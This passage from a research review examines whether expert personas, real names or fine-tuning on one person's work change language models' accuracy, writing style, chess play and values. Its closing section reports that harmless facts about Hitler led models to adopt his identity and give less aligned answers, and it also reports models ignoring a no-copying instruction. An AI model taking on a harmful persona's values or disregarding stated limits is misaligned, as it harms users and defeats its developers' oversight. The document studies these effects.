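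Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Viable Threat on News Reading*, came closer to measuring values. They fine-tuned Grover on American news and used an automatic classifier to score the political slant of its articles from −42 (left) to +42 (right). An article generated for Breitbart under Jack Montgomery's name scored +14, and one for CNN under Eugene Scott's name scored −11. The two articles differed in outlet, writer and headline, so any of these could have caused the difference in slant. Isolating the writer's effect would require changing only the byline.

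## Does naming an expert in the prompt make a model more accurate?

One early experiment did change only the byline, though in code instead of news. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Like a base model, it continued a file with the most likely code, not necessarily the best, so a respected programmer's name might lead it to write better code.

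Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot an unfinished web program and had it write a function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. If the function pastes user input straight into the database command, an attacker can type a command in place of an address. This flaw is called SQL injection. The researchers made sixteen changes to the program, one at a time, collected up to 25 usable suggestions for each version, and scanned them for the flaw. In one version, they listed the author as Andrey Petrov, lead author of urllib3, Python's most popular add-on library. In another, they listed Hammond Pearce, the lead author of their own paper.

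| Change to the file | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Tabs in place of spaces | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Comment reworded | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Comment asks for secure code | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Spelling mistakes added | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| A safe database function added above | 0 of 18 (0%) |
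| An unsafe database function added above | 17 of 18 (94%) |

With Petrov's name in the file, the model wrote only two fewer vulnerable programs than with the unchanged file. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur 73% of the time if the change had no effect. The corresponding figure for Pearce's name against the unchanged file is 14%. The difference between the two names looks more unusual, at 3%, but seventeen versions of the file make 136 possible pairs, and a few of those would differ this much by chance.

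Twelve of the sixteen changes, including the request for secure code, increased the number of vulnerable programs. Adding Pearce's name increased it about as much as rewording a comment did, so the result may have nothing to do with Pearce's reputation as a programmer. Every suggestion was for the same function, so collecting more of them would not show whether Petrov's name helps with other code. Testing that would require many functions and many names, including those of unknown programmers and famously careless ones.

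The two largest effects came from adding another function to the file. None of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable when a safe database function was above the gap, and nearly all were when the function was unsafe. A sample of someone's work seems to be much stronger evidence about who is writing than a name is.

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated part of the study on a newer version of Copilot. They found that the share of vulnerable Python suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%, but they did not repeat the test with authors' names.

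### Champions' names in chess

Chess should be a good way to test the effect of famous names, because game records list the players and a model's playing strength is easy to measure. In a blog post, Carlini described how he had a language model play chess by continuing a game record. The record's header listed Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. Carlini thought these details didn't matter much, but did not run a comparison. *UniMaia* (2026) used a similar header with both names and ratings, so its results can't separate the effect of a champion's name from that of a high rating.

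*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) compared several prompts for a chess-playing model, including a game header naming Carlsen. The best-performing prompts called the model a "chess grandmaster" and also told it to choose from a list of legal moves, so the list alone could explain their advantage.

There is also reason to expect that naming a chess champion would improve GPT-4's play only slightly. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper as stating that GPT-4's pretraining data included only chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, which is strong club level. A name can raise the standard of play by steering the model away from imitating weak players, but OpenAI had already removed most of their games.

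In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) built a small chess model that accepts written instructions, such as "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime". The four main tests of whether it follows instructions use descriptions of playing styles instead of players' names. When the prompt asked for an early queen exchange, training the model to follow descriptions more closely raised the share of games with one from 53% to 67%. The model's strength without a prompt hardly changed.

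A model can adopt a style of chess without the skill to play it well. Badanin explains that a model that literally follows a prompt to attack at all costs gives up pieces without a plan and loses, because it doesn't search ahead. Naming Carlsen in the prompt could have a similar effect if the model imitates his style without his calculation.

### Expert job titles on exam questions

Tests on assistant models have mostly used job titles. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) used personas defined by age, gender, skin colour or field of expertise, and none were real individuals, though the paper is sometimes cited as evidence that impersonating people improves performance. The researchers gave Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU and asked which answer it would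 choose "if you were" a certain expert. The model scored higher when the expert's field matched the question than when it didn't. The study had no condition without a persona, so the right expert may have raised scores or the wrong one may have lowered them.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) included that missing condition in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school. They tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. The twelve prompt conditions were no persona, a "world-class" expert in each of eight fields, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered every question 25 times under each condition.

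No expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt on GPQA, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. With 66 comparisons between personas and the plain prompt, an odd result or two is unsurprising. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas significantly improved only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five of the experts raised its accuracy, the engineer by 8.9 points.

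Some expert personas also made models worse. When the persona's field did not match the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 42% of trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. In this case, strong identity adoption reduced the model's competence.

Two features of the experiment by Basil and colleagues limit what its null result can show. First, the system prompt, the standing instruction given before each question, already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore measured what an expert title adds to praise for intelligence, and a neutral prompt might have left more room for improvement. Second, the 95% intervals around the child's and the engineer's gains extend about six or seven points either way, so the experiment could have ruled out a large general benefit but would usually have missed one of two or three points.

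A larger study did find benefits of roughly that size. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. Some prompts named a fixed field, such as "expert in biology". Others named an expertise that a separate model had written to match the question, at one of three levels of detail (for example, history, ancient history or Minoan civilization).

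Across all models and tasks, the two more detailed kinds of expert significantly improved accuracy, while broad and fixed experts had no clear effect. Each step towards a more specialised expert raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. The effect varied a good deal between models. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with moderately specialised experts and got worse on none, whereas Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with the most specialised experts, twice as many as it improved on.

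The gains may come entirely from hints about the question's topic rather than from the expert's identity. One of the expert descriptions was "properties of the ceiling function", which identifies the mathematics the question is about. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test a prompt that said only "this question concerns the ceiling function", which might work just as well. The hints came from a 27-billion-parameter model, much larger than some of the models tested.

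Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested irrelevant details, using twelve ordinary first names, such as Gustavo and Yumi, and six favourite colours. These significantly lowered scores on between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. The measure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it uses the worst result among the names or colours, and the worst of twelve noisy results tends to be low even if names have no effect. But a separate analysis that did not select the worst cases also found that irrelevant details reduced accuracy on average.

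This complicates naming an expert to make a model more accurate, because a real person's name is associated with a nationality, a period and hobbies as well as a profession. If models respond to a favourite colour, they may respond to those other details too.

### When the persona costs accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found larger losses in small models. They wrote eight expert personas matched to kinds of task and four personas for general roles, such as a critic. They compared these on MMLU, on open-ended tasks that another language model graded from 1 to 10, and on harmful requests that a model should refuse. The paper also introduces PRISM, which trains a model to use persona-like behaviour only on requests where it seems to help.

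| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, average of 12 personas | MMLU, matched expert | Writing, no persona | Writing, matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.05 | 7.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 7.35 | 7.20 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 7.95 | 7.70 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 7.60 | 6.25 |

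The matched expert persona lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models. In three of them it did no better than the average persona, so most of the loss seems to come from having any persona in the prompt. Longer persona descriptions also did more harm than short ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

Some of the loss probably comes from failures to answer in the required form. On the social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and poor recall alone doesn't easily explain a score below that.

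One example does look like a real reasoning failure. Mistral-7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine such outcomes instead of one.

The scores in the table give little support to Hu and colleagues' conclusion that expert personas help with writing. The matched expert persona raised the writing score in only one of the five models, by 0.1. It helped more on some other open-ended tasks, such as science explanations, where it raised Qwen's score from 7.95 to 8.55. Hu and colleagues attribute that gain to a more structured format that suits the grader, and think the persona adds no new facts.

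The safety result is stronger. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. But this persona is close to an instruction to refuse, so the result doesn't show that subject expertise makes a model safer. The two R1 models refused almost nothing with any persona. Their extra training in step-by-step reasoning seems to have removed their safety training, which left no refusal behaviour for a prompt to bring out.

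### Does a strategist play better?

Exam questions might be a poor test of expertise, since much of an expert's work is making decisions. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested personas in PERIL, a war game based loosely on Risk. From 175,000 invented personas, they chose 50, such as a retired intelligence officer and a genealogist, that varied as much as possible in traits such as strategic thinking and military experience.

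A program chose moves at random, in proportion to weights assigned before the games to a list of rules, such as attacking when the player had at least twice the defender's units. In one version of the experiment, the language model read its persona and set the weights itself. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, with items such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions," and a fixed scoring key turned its answers into weights.

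When GPT-4o set the weights itself, a persona's rating for strategic thinking had almost no correlation with its results (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs). With the questionnaire, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.40. So the model could answer questions about strategy as a strategist would, but mostly failed to apply this when asked for decisions. A model told to be Napoleon might similarly talk like a general without playing any differently, unless the prompt makes it base its choices on the character.

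The questionnaire result is also limited because the tournament had no player without a persona, so it doesn't show that a strategist plays better than the plain model. The rankings of individual personas were unstable, correlating at only 0.28 between the two questionnaire runs. In the first run, a geopolitical strategist ranked first and a young child ranked last, but a person afraid of throwing things away finished in the top five. The top five were within a point of each other on the skill scale, whereas the child was three points below the next worst player.

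### Could flawed questions be hiding a benefit?

Defenders of expert prompts can reply that the exams are flawed. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a persona that makes the model more accurate will lower its score. The strength of this reply depends on how many official answers are wrong.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched a sample of MMLU against an earlier expert review, which had marked 9 of the 373 shared questions (2.4%) as flawed. These questions would hide the most benefit from an expert persona if the plain model gave the wrong official answer to all nine and the persona gave the true answer. The persona would then score 2.4 points lower overall because of them, enough to cancel a gain of about 2.5 points on the other questions. Wrong official answers at this rate could therefore hide a small benefit but not a large one.

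Other kinds of flaw are more common. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to check exam questions, flagged at least one fault in 84% of the MMLU questions it examined, two or more writing flaws in 64%, and contamination in 45%. Contamination means that the question is available online, so a model may have memorised the answer. A persona can't raise accuracy much on questions the model has memorised. If it raised accuracy by five points on only the other 55%, the overall gain would be less than three points.

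Flawed questions could therefore explain why a modest benefit is hard to detect, but they don't easily explain the losses. Memorised answers should make scores less sensitive to any persona, yet Hu and colleagues found large drops on the same benchmark. The error rates for MMLU also don't apply to GPQA, which Basil and colleagues used because its questions are much harder.

Evidence from questions without an answer key is similar. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles, and found small overall differences. Personas did best on requests for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts often did better on explanations of concepts. Errors in an answer key can't explain these results, but the questions were constructed, and the scores may not match users' preferences.

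Researchers could easily test this objection by removing the flawed questions and recalculating the scores from the models' existing answers. If the flawed questions were hiding a real benefit, expert personas should improve accuracy on the questions that remain.

### Why it is easier to make a model worse

Personas that imply ignorance lower scores more readily than expert personas raise them. In the Wharton study, all three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's scores on GPQA, and one of them, a toddler, also lowered GPT-4o's. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that average accuracy on MMLU rose with the level of education given in the prompt. But in computer science and law, expert personas on average ranked below no persona.

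Salewski and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where Vicuna had ten turns to work out which of two slot machines paid more. Its winnings rose as the age it was told to play increased from 2 to 20, then did not change significantly up to 60.

The mixture formula gives one possible explanation. In the earlier example of an unfinished proof, the mathematician was right 90% of the time and the student 30%, so the chance of a correct step more than doubled once it was clear that the mathematician was writing. If post-training has already made the mathematician 95% likely, the probability of a correct step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%. Naming the mathematician can then add at most three percentage points, far fewer than the 57 that naming the student can take away.

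On this account, an expert prompt adds little because developers have already rewarded the model for accurate answers, which brings its default character close to the most competent author it can imitate. This would also explain why a trivia site's web address could raise a small base model's score by several points, while putting "world-class expert" in a chatbot's prompt does so little.

But there are other explanations, and the existing experiments don't separate them well. The simplest is that a model can hold back knowledge it has but can't supply knowledge it lacks. A model can follow a toddler prompt by giving wrong answers, but an expert prompt adds nothing because correct answers are already the model's default goal. This would produce the same pattern even if post-training had not selected a competent author.

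Alternatively, expert prompts may help, but the extra text may interfere with answering and cancel the benefit. The drops in accuracy from adding first names, favourite colours and unrelated personas support this. "Act as an expert" may also lead the model to draw mostly on non-experts' impressions of experts, a problem that could be worse for famous names.

The best test would compare a base model with the assistant made from it, using the same questions and the same sample answers to set the format. If post-training has already selected a good author, an expert's name should clearly help the base model and do little for the assistant, and the benefit should shrink across checkpoints saved during post-training. If missing knowledge limits accuracy, the name should do little for either model. If extra text interferes, an irrelevant sentence of the same length should reduce accuracy as much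 as a persona does.

A persona can't improve accuracy on questions the model always gets right, and choosing a better author can't help with questions it never gets right. The useful questions are those it answers correctly in, say, 10 of 25 attempts, because a better choice of author could raise that number. Basil and colleagues already have 25 attempts per question. Because middling scores partly reflect luck, a fair comparison would use some attempts without a persona to choose the questions and fresh attempts to measure the effect.

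To test whether naming a real expert helps, the experiment would need to compare well-known experts in the relevant field, equally famous people in other fields, invented people, and plain job titles. It should also present each name both as a byline and in an instruction to act as that person, since a model might be more accurate when it isn't prompted to do an imitation.

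## What does training on one person's work add?

Telling a chatbot that it is an expert rarely makes it more accurate. Fine-tuning a model on one person's work is a stronger intervention, because it can draw on everything that person has published. Researchers have tried it in literary prose, where they can judge the result by asking readers, and in chess, where they can compare moves.

### Imitating acclaimed authors

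For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each task, a writer received twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of one passage, and then wrote up to 450 words with the same content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

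For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, one per author. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained that author's copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages used in the test.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Readers saw only the pair when judging quality, but also saw the author's original passage when judging style.

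| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of choices | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratio of 8.16 means that experts preferred the AI's style about three times in four, not eight times in nine, as odds of 8 to 1 would imply. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If experts choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is about 8. The shares for prompted AI in the table come from the same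 arithmetic. On quality, the experts' preference for fine-tuned AI was modest, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%.

The fine-tuned condition covered fewer authors and only one model, but these differences probably don't explain the reversal. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two conditions author by author, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality. The median gains were 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality.

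The human competitors were other people imitating the authors, though, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would prefer a model's imitation of Atwood to Atwood's own writing. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), explains that readers might have recognised the original passages or found them online. The human imitators also had less text to work from, since fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. The summaries supplied the characters and events, so the test mostly measured sentences and voice, and a model could do well on it without being able to plot a novel.

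The follow-up analyses the same experiment, with 131 general readers, so it isn't an independent replication. In its count of majority verdicts on each pair, experts preferred the human's writing in 82.7% of the pairs with prompted AI, and the AI's in 62% of the pairs with fine-tuned AI.

It also reports the judges' reasons. General readers often preferred whatever was easiest to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and the characters' motives. But after learning which excerpts were AI-generated, one expert worried that they had looked mainly for readability. The experts may have preferred fine-tuned AI partly because its prose was smooth.

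### Adding the author or removing the chatbot?

Fine-tuning could have helped by teaching the model an author's craft, or just by removing the model's usual habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour the second explanation. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores.

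To find out why, the study used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Clichés, for example, might make a text both easier to detect and less pleasant to read. If so, the link between detectability and dislike should weaken once the analysis takes their density into account. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link in the prompted excerpts and 1.3% in the fine-tuned ones, and the latter figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

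This only partly supports their explanation. Together, the three style features they tested accounted for about a quarter of the link in the prompted excerpts, so something they didn't measure accounted for most of it. So few fine-tuned excerpts were flagged that there was also little variation in detectability left to explain. Nobody edited the clichés out of a prompted excerpt to see whether experts then liked it more.

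A more direct test would be to fine-tune another copy of GPT-4o on a mix of other novelists' books. If readers thought it wrote as well as the copy trained on Atwood, little of the gain in quality would come from training on Atwood in particular. The gain in stylistic fidelity should mostly disappear, because it depends on training on the right author.

In the persona selection model's terms, a chatbot prompted to write like Atwood may be the Assistant playing Atwood, with the Assistant's phrasing showing through. Fine-tuning seems to remove much of the Assistant's influence, at least from the prose.

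### Prompted imitations of ordinary writers

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured how much of a model's own style remains when it has only a prompt to work from. The test used 50 bloggers, whom a model is unlikely to know by name. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, wrote its own version of a post from a neutral summary and different kinds of information about the blogger. LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognise authorship, then scored how similar the result was to the blogger's real writing.

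| Compared with a blogger's real posts | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Qwen, given five sample posts | 0.508 |
| Qwen, given a description of the blogger's style | 0.502 |
| Qwen, given samples, style statistics and posts by others to avoid imitating | 0.494 |
| Qwen, told nothing about the blogger | 0.484 |

Every imitation resembled the target blogger's writing less than a random other blogger's writing did. Five sample posts closed only about 9% of the distance between Qwen's default writing and the target blogger's.

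The prompts did change how Qwen wrote for each person, but the changes were small next to what all its writing had in common. When Sawant compared Qwen's imitations with one another, two randomly chosen imitations of the same blogger were more alike than two of different bloggers 92% of the time.

Using another language model to judge the imitations gave misleading results. The judge listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the imitations for them. Imitations based on a style description had 54% of the traits, whereas the bloggers' own posts had 43%. A language model had also written the style descriptions from the bloggers' posts, so these imitations were partly written to match the judge's list.

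Newer models have the same difficulty. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and asked for a review of another product. They chose customers with very consistent styles, which should make the task easier. An imitation counted as successful if LUAR placed it as close to the customer's reviews as two texts by the same person usually are. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time.

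Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but mostly by copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples under each of two prompts, even though one prompt forbade copying. Two sets of real reviews by the same customers had only 58 exact matches. A high authorship score can therefore reflect plagiarism, which an experiment with a famous author would also have to rule out. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that they checked their fine-tuned models for verbatim copying and found none.

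Sawant suggests that closing the gap will take training, but did not test this. The experiment with novelists also suggests this, although it used readers and AI detectors instead of an authorship score. Running LUAR on the output of the thirty fine-tuned models would make the results comparable.

Even a perfect authorship score would be little evidence of skill, because the patterns that identify an author need not be the ones that make the writing good. When Stropkay and colleagues retrained their single-author models on text with all the content words hidden, leaving only words like "the" and "of", the models still learned reliable patterns for five of the eight authors.

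### Chess models of individual players

Chess allows a finer comparison, because researchers can check a model's prediction against the move a player actually made. Maia is a neural network trained on human games to predict the moves of a typical player at a given rating. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned separate copies of Maia on individual players from the website Lichess. Their main test covered 400 amateurs, each with at least 20,000 games. They also varied the number of games and left out the opening moves, which are easy to predict.

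| Games by the player | Moves predicted by the best ordinary Maia | Moves predicted by the player's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns in those games. Fine-tuning on 40,000 games raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but the model still predicted two moves in five incorrectly.

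Yet this small advantage was enough to identify people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on 100 games by an unknown player and picked the model that predicted the most moves. It was the right player's model 98% of the time. Suppose 100 games contain 3,000 of the player's moves. A model that predicts 55% of them gets 1,650 right and one that predicts 50% gets 1,500, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 27. So a model can be reliably matched to one person and still behave much like a model of anyone else at that level.

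The fitted models reproduce a player's errors as well as their good moves. They predict the player's moves better than ordinary Maia at every level of move quality, including serious mistakes. When the researchers identified players using only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%. Players seem to make characteristic mistakes.

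Later work needs far less data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with only 20 games by the target player. They first trained a model on varied players with long records. Each player had an embedding, a short list of numbers that determines whom the model imitates. For a new player, they started with the embedding of the most similar existing player and adjusted it. Most of the imitation therefore comes from other people's games, and the 20 games mainly determine which people's.

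All these players were amateurs, but users who name a chess player in a prompt generally want a champion. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted embeddings for 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer, Tal and Kasparov. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5% on average, and from 45.2% to 45.3% for Kasparov. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also seen smaller gains in early attempts with grandmasters. They suggest that the strongest players mostly choose nearly optimal moves, which leaves less room for a personal model to help.

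Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that matching exact moves is too strict a test of style, so they also compared the overall mix of moves, using a measure on which 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Fitting the embeddings reduced the average difference from 0.159 to 0.141, and letting the model look ahead reduced it to 0.101. But looking ahead also cut the share of correctly predicted moves to 26.3%, and the researchers acknowledge that it may simply smooth out the mix. They didn't measure how well the models played. They trained only the embeddings, starting from Maia's setting for players rated above 2000, so there is little reason to expect the Kasparov model to play as well as Kasparov.

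### When an imitator can beat its sources

According to an earlier section, conditioning can't make a model better than the best author it has learned to imitate. That holds when the model picks each word or move in proportion to its learned probability, but it can fail when the model always picks the most likely option. A setting called temperature controls how the model picks. At 1 it follows its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option.

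*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when a model that imitates several sources can outperform all of them. At temperature 1 it can't, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Near temperature 0, it takes something like a majority vote, which can outperform every source.

If a model averages several people's play and always picks the most likely move, it removes the mistakes they don't share but makes shared ones more frequent. For example, three players might reach the same position, each finding the good move 40% of the time and otherwise making a favourite mistake. If each player has a different favourite mistake, the good move has an average probability of 40% and each mistake has 20%, so the model plays the good move every time, which none of the players could do. If all three have the same favourite mistake, it has a probability of 60%, and the model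 makes it every time.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of Lichess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. Near temperature 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The gain came largely from a small share of positions, where avoiding a mistake mattered most. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in its training data.

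The argument also applies to a model trained on one person. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a single expert usually finds the best move and otherwise picks at random, a model at low temperature will outplay that expert, because no random error is the most likely choice. But real people's errors are only partly random. Players can be identified by their blunders, which suggests that many blunders are habits, and a low temperature would preserve those. If a player falls for a certain trap 60% of the time, a faithful model at low temperature would fall for it every time.

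Training on only one person's work also loses the main benefit of the vote. In another of their proofs, each expert is good at a different part of the task and guesses at the rest. The combined model does well on every part because the random guesses are scattered across many answers, so the specialist's answer gets the most votes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), extends this work with simulated experts and also finds that diverse training data helps a model exceed its sources. A developer who wants the best possible investment adviser therefore has some reason to train on many good investors instead of only on Warren Buffett.

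### Where the skill comes from

Chess accuracy kept rising with the number of games, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of a novelist's complete works and how often readers preferred the AI's writing. GPT-4o could probably already write good literary prose, and had perhaps already learned about these authors, so fine-tuning mostly brought out an existing ability. If it had been learning to write well from these books, more books should have helped. Maia had no earlier data on an anonymous Lichess player, so it had to learn that player's habits from the games.

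This evidence is indirect, because even the shortest body of work may have been enough, and prolific authors may be harder to imitate. It also comes from writing, where style is a large part of the skill. Being able to write sentences like Marilynne Robinson's is valuable, but a chess player who shares Kasparov's taste in openings may still lose every game. For most of the experts that users name, such as investors and scientists, the skill is being right about things, which is closer to chess. No experiment here shows that training on one such person's work makes a model better at that person's job.

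None of these studies measured values either. The researchers fine-tuned each of the thirty models on everything one author had published, including any essays and memoirs, but asked the models only for short literary excerpts. They could also have asked for moral or political opinions and compared the answers with ordinary GPT-4o's, as others have since done with models fine-tuned on facts about a dictator.

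## Do a person's values come along with the identity?

Early work on this question measured toxic language. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues assigned personas to GPT-3.5 in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) and collected more than half a million pieces of text. A persona could make the text significantly more toxic, according to the summary in *Behind the Screen* (Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly, 2024). But toxic language is weak evidence about values, because a model can be rude while imitating someone and still refuse to help with a crime. Later experiments tested models' moral opinions, decisions and willingness to help with harmful requests.

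### Harmless facts about Hitler

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether biographical facts alone could lead a model to adopt a person's values. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open chatbot, up to 32 in-context examples about Adolf Hitler. Each was a harmless question with a first-person answer, on subjects such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. None expressed a moral or political view, and no single example was enough to identify him.

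The researchers then asked two sets of five questions, with each question in a separate conversation that began with the same facts. The first set covered biographical details such as the speaker's name and year of birth, and another model judged whether the answers matched Hitler's. The second set included questions about what the speaker would do as ruler of the world and what it really thought about women and men. The judge scored these answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how well they fit the values of a harmless assistant. The researchers asked each question 20 times, so each overall score summarises 100 answers.

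Llama began to identify as Hitler after five to ten facts. The share of answers in which it did so followed the S-shaped curve described earlier and passed 50% at about six facts. Llama's alignment score fell at the same time, from about 92 to about 53.

Berczi and colleagues also report that Llama reached "only 20-30% alignment" at 32 facts, and they don't explain how this fits with a score of 53. They may have measured the 53 at fewer facts, soon after the identity took hold. Or 53 may be an average score, while the percentage is the share of answers that scored high enough to count as aligned. For example, if a quarter of the answers scored 90 and the rest averaged 41, the average would be 53. Either way, the average on these five questions fell by about 40 points or more.

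The drop was much smaller on a wider set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society. Llama's average fell from about 91 to 74. If the 38 include the original five, and the number of facts was the same, the other 33 fell by about 14 points on average. Answers to many of the questions about AI hardly changed with the persona. The original five questions probably exaggerate how much a persona changes a model's answers in general, because they invite sweeping statements about power, gender and humanity, on which Hitler's views are notorious.

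GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily as Llama, levelling off at around 90%, but its alignment score on the five questions fell only to between 70 and 80. Two other open models showed the same pattern as Llama, with GPT-OSS 120B the most resistant.

Most users don't want to imitate a dictator, so the runs on US presidents are closer to ordinary use. Given 32 facts about Abraham Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt or George Washington, models gave president-related answers 40–60% of the time, so the method can also evoke widely admired people. But a president-related answer need not express that president's values, and Berczi and colleagues do not report whether a model given Lincoln's biography also took on his views.

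The ranking of the two main models reversed when the persona was a fictional character, the Terminator, a film robot that is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt was set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after one fact about the character and levelled off at 70–79% with more facts. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 facts. A model's resistance to one persona therefore poorly predicts its resistance to another.

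Fine-tuning on old bird names had made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century, but putting up to 90 examples in a prompt produced essentially no change. Lists of German cities or Israeli dishes in a prompt also had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character who appears widely in the training data. If so, a list of facts about a little-known expert would change a model's answers much less than a list about Hitler or Lincoln.

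### Fine-tuned identities are harder to reverse

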